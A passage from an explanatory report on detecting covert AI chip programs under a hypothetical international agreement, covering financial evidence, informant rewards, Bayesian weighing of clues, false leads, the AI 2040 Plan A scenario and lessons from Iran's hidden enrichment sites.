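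### Payments that stay inside the country

The biggest limit on payment evidence is that a state can pay all its domestic suppliers without involving a foreign bank. Even if a ministry and its supplier use different banks, the central bank can settle the payment between them.

The effect depends on what the state has to import. The following upper limits on foreign payments cover the first three years of the smaller covert program, with 100,000 H100e. They are based on the earlier cost estimates and use the lawful chip price.

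| State | Bought abroad | Foreign payments | Share of the program's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle power without chips | Servers, network, power and cooling equipment | $4.8 billion | 75% |
| Great power without chips | Servers and network | $3.8 billion | 59% |
| Middle power that already owns its servers | Power and cooling equipment | $1.0 billion | 38% |
| Great power that already owns its servers | Nothing | $0 | 0% |

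A great power that made all its own chips would not need to pay for its program through foreign banks. Those banks could then monitor every payment they handled perfectly and still learn nothing about the program. The absence of suspicious payments in a foreign bank regulator's records is therefore very weak evidence that such a state is complying.

A state might also keep some foreign purchases away from American banks. China has its own system for cross-border payments in yuan, and a foreign distributor could accept yuan in an account at a Chinese bank. FATF notes that some states are exploring alternatives to SWIFT, the messaging network that most banks use for international payments, partly to avoid contact with countries that might enforce sanctions. The distributor's own government could still demand its sales records, but only if it had identified the distributor.

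A covert program could also pay in cryptocurrency. FATF attributes the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange ByBit in February 2025 to North Korea. That sum could have bought 30,000 H100s at the smuggler's price, if sellers had been willing to accept it. But payments on public blockchains leave a permanent record that anyone can examine. Services that mix different owners' funds make the record harder to follow but don't erase it. A seller who wanted ordinary money would have to exchange the cryptocurrency, often through a company that must identify its customers.

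### Foreign sellers, spies and rewards

Supporters of financial monitoring can reply that a foreign seller has to be paid. "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction," BIS said when it released its guidance to banks, according to the law firm MassPoint PLLC. This is a good argument for monitoring new chip imports, but it doesn't apply to chips the state already owns or makes.

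Even when goods are imported, a ministry that buys them from a domestic dealer may be several steps away from the foreign payment. In that case, bank records can lead to the dealer's supplier, but investigators would need the dealer's books or an informant to get further.

Intelligence services can partly make up for the lack of domestic records by hacking banks. Using documents from Edward Snowden, Der Spiegel reported in 2013 that the NSA had a financial database with 180 million records in 2011. About 84 percent were credit card transactions, from which analysts would learn little about how a ministry pays a state-owned builder. Documents that hackers released in 2017 suggested that the NSA had also gained access to a Dubai company that connects Middle Eastern banks to SWIFT, but the company denied it.

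These reports make it plausible that a capable intelligence service could read some payments inside a suspected state, but it would still have to recognize the relevant ones. A large state bank handles millions of transfers a day, and a payment from a ministry to a construction firm is ordinary. Access would be most useful once analysts had a name, such as a trading house that had funded a front company abroad. They could then see who else the trading house paid at home, perhaps including a builder or an electricity company, and look for the sites those companies served.

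People inside the banks and suppliers could also come forward, as the two employees did in Atlanta. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, encourages informants by paying them 10 to 30 percent of the monetary sanctions it collects with their help. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report secret AI work, and cite three informants who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The firm paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million, or 20 percent.

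Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes proposed American legislation that would create a similar but separate reward program for export violations. The legislation would also raise the maximum civil penalty to the greater of $1.2 million per violation or four times the value of the transaction. For the $80 million server order, the penalty could reach $320 million. If the program paid the SEC's percentages, an informant could receive $32 million to $96 million, far more than most employees of a distributor or freight company would earn in a lifetime.

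Suppose ten foreign companies helped supply a covert program, and ten people at each knew enough to be suspicious. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance of coming forward in a given year, the chance that at least one would within three years would be about 26 percent. If rewards raised the yearly chance to 1 percent, that figure would be about 95 percent. Both rates are guesses, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, but it shows how even a small increase in willingness to talk could make a report much more likely.

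The SEC's model would need changes for an AI agreement. The SEC pays informants when it collects money from an offender, but nobody could count on collecting a fine from a government running a covert program, so members of the agreement would have to pay into a reward fund in advance. A reward of $50 million would be less than 1 percent of the $6.4 billion the smaller program would cost over three years. The fund would also need people to check claims, since a large reward would attract false ones.

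Rewards would work best on people outside the suspected state, such as a distributor's sales staff or an employee of the front company's bank. They could report safely, but they might know only that the buyer had lied about some servers. An accountant at the ministry would know much more, but would need a safe way to contact the fund and a way to leave the country with their family.

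## How separate clues add up to a finding

An informant, a bank and a customs office may each hold one suspicious detail. No single detail shows that a covert program exists, so analysts need a way to judge how strong the combined evidence is.

### Multiplying the odds

Probability theory has a standard method for this, called Bayes' rule. For independent clues, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio for clue A × ratio for clue B × ratio for clue C

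where each ratio is the likelihood ratio of one clue. *Odds* are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one.

Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a state has a covert program, or odds of 1 to 19. They then find three clues. The numbers below are invented.

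| Clue | Chance of seeing it if there is a program | Chance of seeing it if there is none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 AI chips never reach their declared address | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A power company orders a large transformer for no known project | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| A company formed four months ago buys fast network switches | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |

The three ratios multiply to 15, which raises the odds from 1/19 to 15/19, or 0.79. None of the clues was strong alone, but together they raised the probability from 5 percent to 44 percent.

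The result depends heavily on the probability analysts assign before seeing the clues. With the same clues, analysts who started at 1 percent would end at 13 percent, and those who started at 20 percent would end at 79 percent. Two intelligence services could therefore interpret every document the same way and still disagree about whether to act.

The chances in the "none" column are as high as 20 percent because lawful firms and ordinary smugglers produce the same clues. Epoch AI calculates that smuggled chips, at its median estimate, would make up roughly a third of China's total computing power, and no AI agreement was in force when they arrived. Obscure buyers are also common. C4ADS (2026) found that some restricted chips had passed through companies without credentials.

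The weight of a clue also depends on how analysts found it. If one lawful transformer order in a thousand looks unexplained, an unexplained order at an address they already suspected would be striking. But if they had searched 5,000 orders from across the country, they would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one even if no program existed. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, so finding one would be almost no evidence of a program.

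Failed searches are evidence too. Suppose the analysts also looked for revealing tenders, suspicious bank reports and missing specialists, and found none. If each failed search had a likelihood ratio of 0.8, the probability would fall from 44 to 29 percent. Analysts who record only what they find will overestimate the probability.

### Clues with a common cause

The example assumed that the clues were independent, but purchases rarely are. Clues are independent if, once analysts know whether a program exists, finding one does not make another more likely.

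One private smuggler could have been behind all three clues. He might have diverted the chips to a cloud company that wanted to rent them out, and set up the new company to buy switches for the cloud company. The cloud company might then have asked the power company for a larger connection, which led to the transformer order.

A covert ministry would have needed the same things. Suppose that whenever chips go missing, the new company appears 80 percent of the time and the transformer order then follows half the time, whoever the final buyer is. The chance of seeing all three clues is

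with a program: 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24%

without a program: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8%

Together, the three clues have a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as the missing chips alone. The new company and the transformer add no further evidence, because anyone who diverted the chips would have needed both. The probability therefore rises from 5 percent to only 14 percent. Multiplying the three separate ratios would have wrongly given 44 percent.

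Most real cases would fall between these two results. Analysts can test for the problem by asking whether they would have expected each new clue from what they already knew. They should also check where each report came from. If a bank, a newspaper and a foreign intelligence service all heard about the missing chips from the same freight clerk, their three reports count as one clue.

If an analyst finds that the new company and the missing chips share a delivery address, the two are probably related. But a private smuggler would have used one address too, so the match doesn't show that a state program was involved.

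### Twenty-five false leads

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart used an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. A test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of them would produce about 25 false leads. If one of the 500 housed a covert program and the test had an 80 percent chance of catching it, each flagged site would have only about a 3 percent chance of housing the program.

The figure of 500 large sites worldwide is probably too low by now. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, counts more than 250 AI data centers that China alone had built or announced by mid-2024. If there were 1,000 large sites, the same test would give 50 false leads.

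The Chinese count is also an example of how easily a reasonable-sounding test can flag too much. Of the 856 companies and other bodies involved in those data centers, 88, or about 10 percent, had documented ties that Strider and SCSP considered a concern. The 856 outnumber the data centers by more than three to one, so if each worked on only one site and the 88 were scattered at random, nearly a third of the sites would have at least one of the 88.

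A follow-up test helps a lot if its errors have different causes from those of the first test. If analysts checked the 25 false leads and any real one with such a test, and it had the same error rates as the first, about one false lead would remain and roughly a third of the surviving leads would be real. Repeating the original test would help much less, because a secret military communications center that looked suspicious the first time would look suspicious again for the same reason.

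Checking lists of known data centers is the easy part of the search. A state could put 10 MW of chips in a former factory that appears on none of them. If analysts screened 100,000 industrial buildings with a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary ones, they would have about 1,000 false leads.

Checking each lead takes effort, especially if inspectors have to visit. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) uses the dispute in *Proving the Negative* to show that governments, not seismologists, decide how much uncertainty to accept. The two governments needed inspections because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections also gave each side a chance to spy. Checking 25 false leads would take more than three years at seven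 visits a year and more than eight years at three.

Financial records can shorten that list before anyone travels. A flagged site whose owner bought 40 MW of backup generators but no fast optical modules is more likely to be an ordinary data center than an AI cluster. Analysts could put it at the bottom of the list without asking for access.

### The Beijing Military City theory

Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge military complex southwest of Beijing could conceal a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is usually defined as AI that matches people at most tasks. This would not be a covert program in the sense used here, because China has joined no agreement that would forbid it. The claim is still a good example of a suspicion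 that lacks the right kind of clue.

Webster points out that the site covers about 1,500 acres, has heavy security and shows signs of underground construction. A nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. He also thinks a single large campus is better for training than scattered sites, because delays between sites slow the work.

American officials have another explanation, that China is building a wartime command center. Next Wave Wire's *Beijing’s Vast New ‘Military City’ Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2026) relays their account from the Financial Times, and says a former government imagery analyst found more than 100 cranes and several possible underground facilities linked by passages. A command center would need guards, bunkers and plenty of land. Nearly everything Webster lists is therefore about as likely under either explanation, so its likelihood ratio is close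 to 1, and multiplying five such ratios still gives about 1.

Webster acknowledges that he found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, in what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that a government committed to a secret program would try to hide the evidence. That is true, but the failed search can still only lower the suspicion or leave it where it was, because finding nothing is almost certain if there is no data center and can't be much more likely if there is one.

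Procurement records could distinguish between the two explanations. A command center needs computers, but it has no obvious use for 400,000 optical modules or cooling equipment that removes 150 MW of heat from servers. If records showed deliveries in those quantities to the site, Webster's theory would deserve serious attention, but nobody has published such a record.

### The AI 2040 estimate

Forecasters have tried to estimate how many chips a state could hide under a real agreement. One estimate comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the future of AI. The project released it on July 9, 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

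The two countries would take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides could audit. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the search in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips sit in data centers too large to hide. Satellites are likely to miss the rest, so investigators would trace those through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. He says the team expects this to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

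The team's analysis of covert projects works in stages, starting with a competent Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal. If the United States also carried out its part competently, the team gives an 80 percent chance that the effort would obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without producing "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so that range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Readers have cited a median of 1.5 million, but a team member noted that this figure does not yet account for detection.

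The next step is to estimate the chance of finding the project once it is running. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, which is the size of the larger program costed earlier and the top of MIRI's guess for unmonitored chips. The team thinks the other side would very likely discover a project that large by 2040, but it is less sure of this than of its later safeguards. Those include reliable lie detectors and audits that check what a computer is doing without exposing its owner's secrets, neither of which is ready for this use today.

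A small yearly chance of detection could add up over time. If a project had a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, it would have a 35 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years. With a 20 percent yearly chance, that would fall to 11 percent. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each year's chance is independent of the years before. That may not hold, because a hiding place that nobody thought of in the first year may work just as well in the tenth.

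Alexander writes that the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage, because progress depends mainly on computing power. In the branch with 500,000 H100e, the project has 0.25 percent of the world's computing power, while about half of the world's total goes to lawful AI research.

The team's members had different intuitions about covert projects, remain substantially uncertain, and believe more work could significantly improve the analysis. They also consider covert projects much more worrying if the agreement starts late, when AI systems are already doing much of the research.

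Alexander applies the 98.5 percent figure to China's chips, but the team's range is a share of the world's computing power. If China held a tenth of the world's total, 1.4 percent of the world's chips would be 14 percent of China's, so inspectors who missed that many would have located only 86 percent of China's chips. Epoch's range for the chips smuggled to China through 2025 is 1.3 million H100e wide, while 1.5 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading chips is only about 300,000. The plan would give investigators far more access than Epoch had, which they would need to narrow the range that much.

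Readers raised other objections in the AI Futures Project discussion that followed the release. One argued that researchers might find and publish a much more efficient way to train AI, which would make a small hidden project dangerous. A supporter of the plan replied that it includes significant attempts to slow such discoveries, and team members say they prefer progress through more chips because methods can leak to a covert project while chips can't. Another reader said the American and Chinese governments could both learn of an efficient method and run it in secret, which would give each a reason not to expose the other.

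Another objection is that a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e, though less than 1 percent of the world's chips, might be enough for a project to do dangerous research even while it fell behind the lawful companies. Some estimates put the human brain at about 10^15 operations a second, close to the peak rate of one H100. On that estimate, which is very uncertain, the hidden stock could match 1.5 million brains.

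### How long Iran hid its enrichment sites

Iran's uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow give some idea of how long a state can hide a large building meant for a forbidden or suspicious purpose. Both plants house centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel or, at higher concentrations, for bombs.

| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Construction under way | About 2001 | By 2006 |
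| Public exposure | August 2002 | September 2009 |
| Uranium gas first enters the centrifuges | June 2003 | Around the start of 2012 |
| Warning before first use | About 10 months | About 27 months |

An Iranian opposition group in exile announced the Natanz site at a press conference in Washington. It also named a front company, Kalaye Electric, which Iran had described as a watch factory. Inspectors later established that Iran had tested centrifuges there. In December 2002 a Washington research institute published satellite images of Natanz and identified it as a probable enrichment plant. American intelligence was reportedly already watching the site.

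Fordow lies inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on September 21, 2009, apparently after learning that Western governments knew. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly. American officials said they had watched the site for several years but needed time to become confident of its purpose.

The size of the Fordow plant was especially useful evidence. Iran had designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a nuclear power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year. A tunnel in a mountain has many possible uses, but a plant of that size made much more sense for a weapons option than for electricity. An AI equivalent might be a ministry's data center with 100,000 training chips and no connection to any public service.

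Both sites became public before Iran could use them, but Iran's centrifuge program as a whole had remained largely hidden for about 17 years after it started in 1985. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that the safeguards system had also largely missed Iraq's program until 1991.

The more important difference is that an AI site can do prohibited training soon after it opens. A new enrichment plant needs months or years to produce enough material for a bomb, so even a late discovery can leave time to respond. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100e would pass the draft agreement's training limit in about seven hours, and 500,000 H100e could complete a run a thousand times the limit in two months. If investigators took three years from the start of construction to find the site, as with Fordow, and construction took 18 months,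 the state would have had 18 months to train models. It could also have copied the finished model elsewhere, so seizing the chips would not remove it.

Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Financial clues can give a warning because many of them, such as orders for transformers and servers, appear before a site opens. An analyst who noticed those purchases promptly could detect a site as early as Natanz was detected, or earlier. But the smuggling investigations took two or three years, and there would be no such warning if the state already owned its chips and building.

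Monitors also tend to improve their methods only after a failure. Allison and Herzog note that Iraq's hidden program led to broader inspection powers and that the Khan network led analysts to combine trade and shipping data. In their model, evasion technology improves smoothly while detection improves in steps. They intend the model to clarify the problem, not to predict outcomes, but the pattern would be dangerous for AI because inspectors might learn how a state had hidden its cluster only by studying a successful breach.

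### How sure to be before acting

Analysts don't need the same level of confidence for every response. A simple rule is to act when

odds that a program exists > harm from acting wrongly / harm from failing to act

If an unnecessary inspection would do one-twentieth as much harm as leaving a real program alone, inspectors should ask for access once the probability that a program exists passes about 5 percent. The other rows below use equally rough assumptions.

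| Response | Harm from acting wrongly, compared with failing to act | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order a satellite image | 1/1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ask for an inspection | 1/20 | 5% |
| Impose sanctions | 1 | 50% |
| Leave the agreement | 10 | 91% |

Leaving the agreement requires the strongest evidence, partly because a false accusation could free every other member to resume the race. Critics of Plan A especially worry about this outcome because the plan would let countries build huge numbers of chips under supervision, and governments could quickly put those chips to forbidden uses if the deal collapsed.

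The three clues with a common cause gave a probability of 14 percent. That would justify ordering a satellite image and requesting an inspection, but not sanctions. Suppose the delivery address is a warehouse, and a new satellite image shows large cooling units on its roof. A private cloud company would need them too, so the image might have a ratio of only 1.5, raising the probability to 19 percent. The state then refuses to let inspectors in. Governments sometimes refuse for innocent reasons, such as protecting a military network, but if the refusal has a ratio of 4, the probability rises to 49 percent. Finally, an engineer who serviced the cooling units tells a foreign intelligence service that the building holds thousands of AI chips and that a ministry's staff run them. If that report has a ratio of 20, the probability reaches 95 percent.

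In this example, the financial records added little to the final confidence in the finding. They were useful mainly because the satellite operator got an address from them and the intelligence service learned which engineer to approach. Investigators could also use them to check the engineer's account, because an invoice for his visit would confirm that he had been there.

Without that kind of follow-up, analysts can easily read too much into purchases. In 2002 the CIA judged that high-strength aluminum tubes Iraq had ordered were for centrifuges, although specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they suited artillery rockets better. After the 2003 invasion, investigators in Iraq concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

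Governments could make these judgments less arbitrary by measuring the likelihood ratios in advance. Daley recommends joint tests by government agencies, AI companies, chipmakers and independent scientists, using agreed assumptions about how a cheat would behave. For example, one team could make 50 staged purchases through front companies while another searched real trade and bank data for them. If the searchers found 20 of the 50 and wrongly flagged 1 percent of lawful buyers, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 40 (40 percent divided by 1 percent). Scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system, but Daley thinks AI would require much shorter cycles.

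Better measurements would not settle how much doubt is acceptable. Daley notes that opponents of a nuclear test ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and they treated any chance that this would work as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult this would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about a hidden warehouse.

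An agreement can be worded so that finding a breach doesn't require proof of what the activity was for. In September 2005, three years after the exposure of Natanz, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed to report nuclear material and activities. The board did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. (In Syria's case, the IAEA concluded only that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.) The draft AI agreement's limit of 16 H100e outside monitored sites would work the same way. Inspectors who found 5,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse could report a breach that day, without working out what the chips had been computing.
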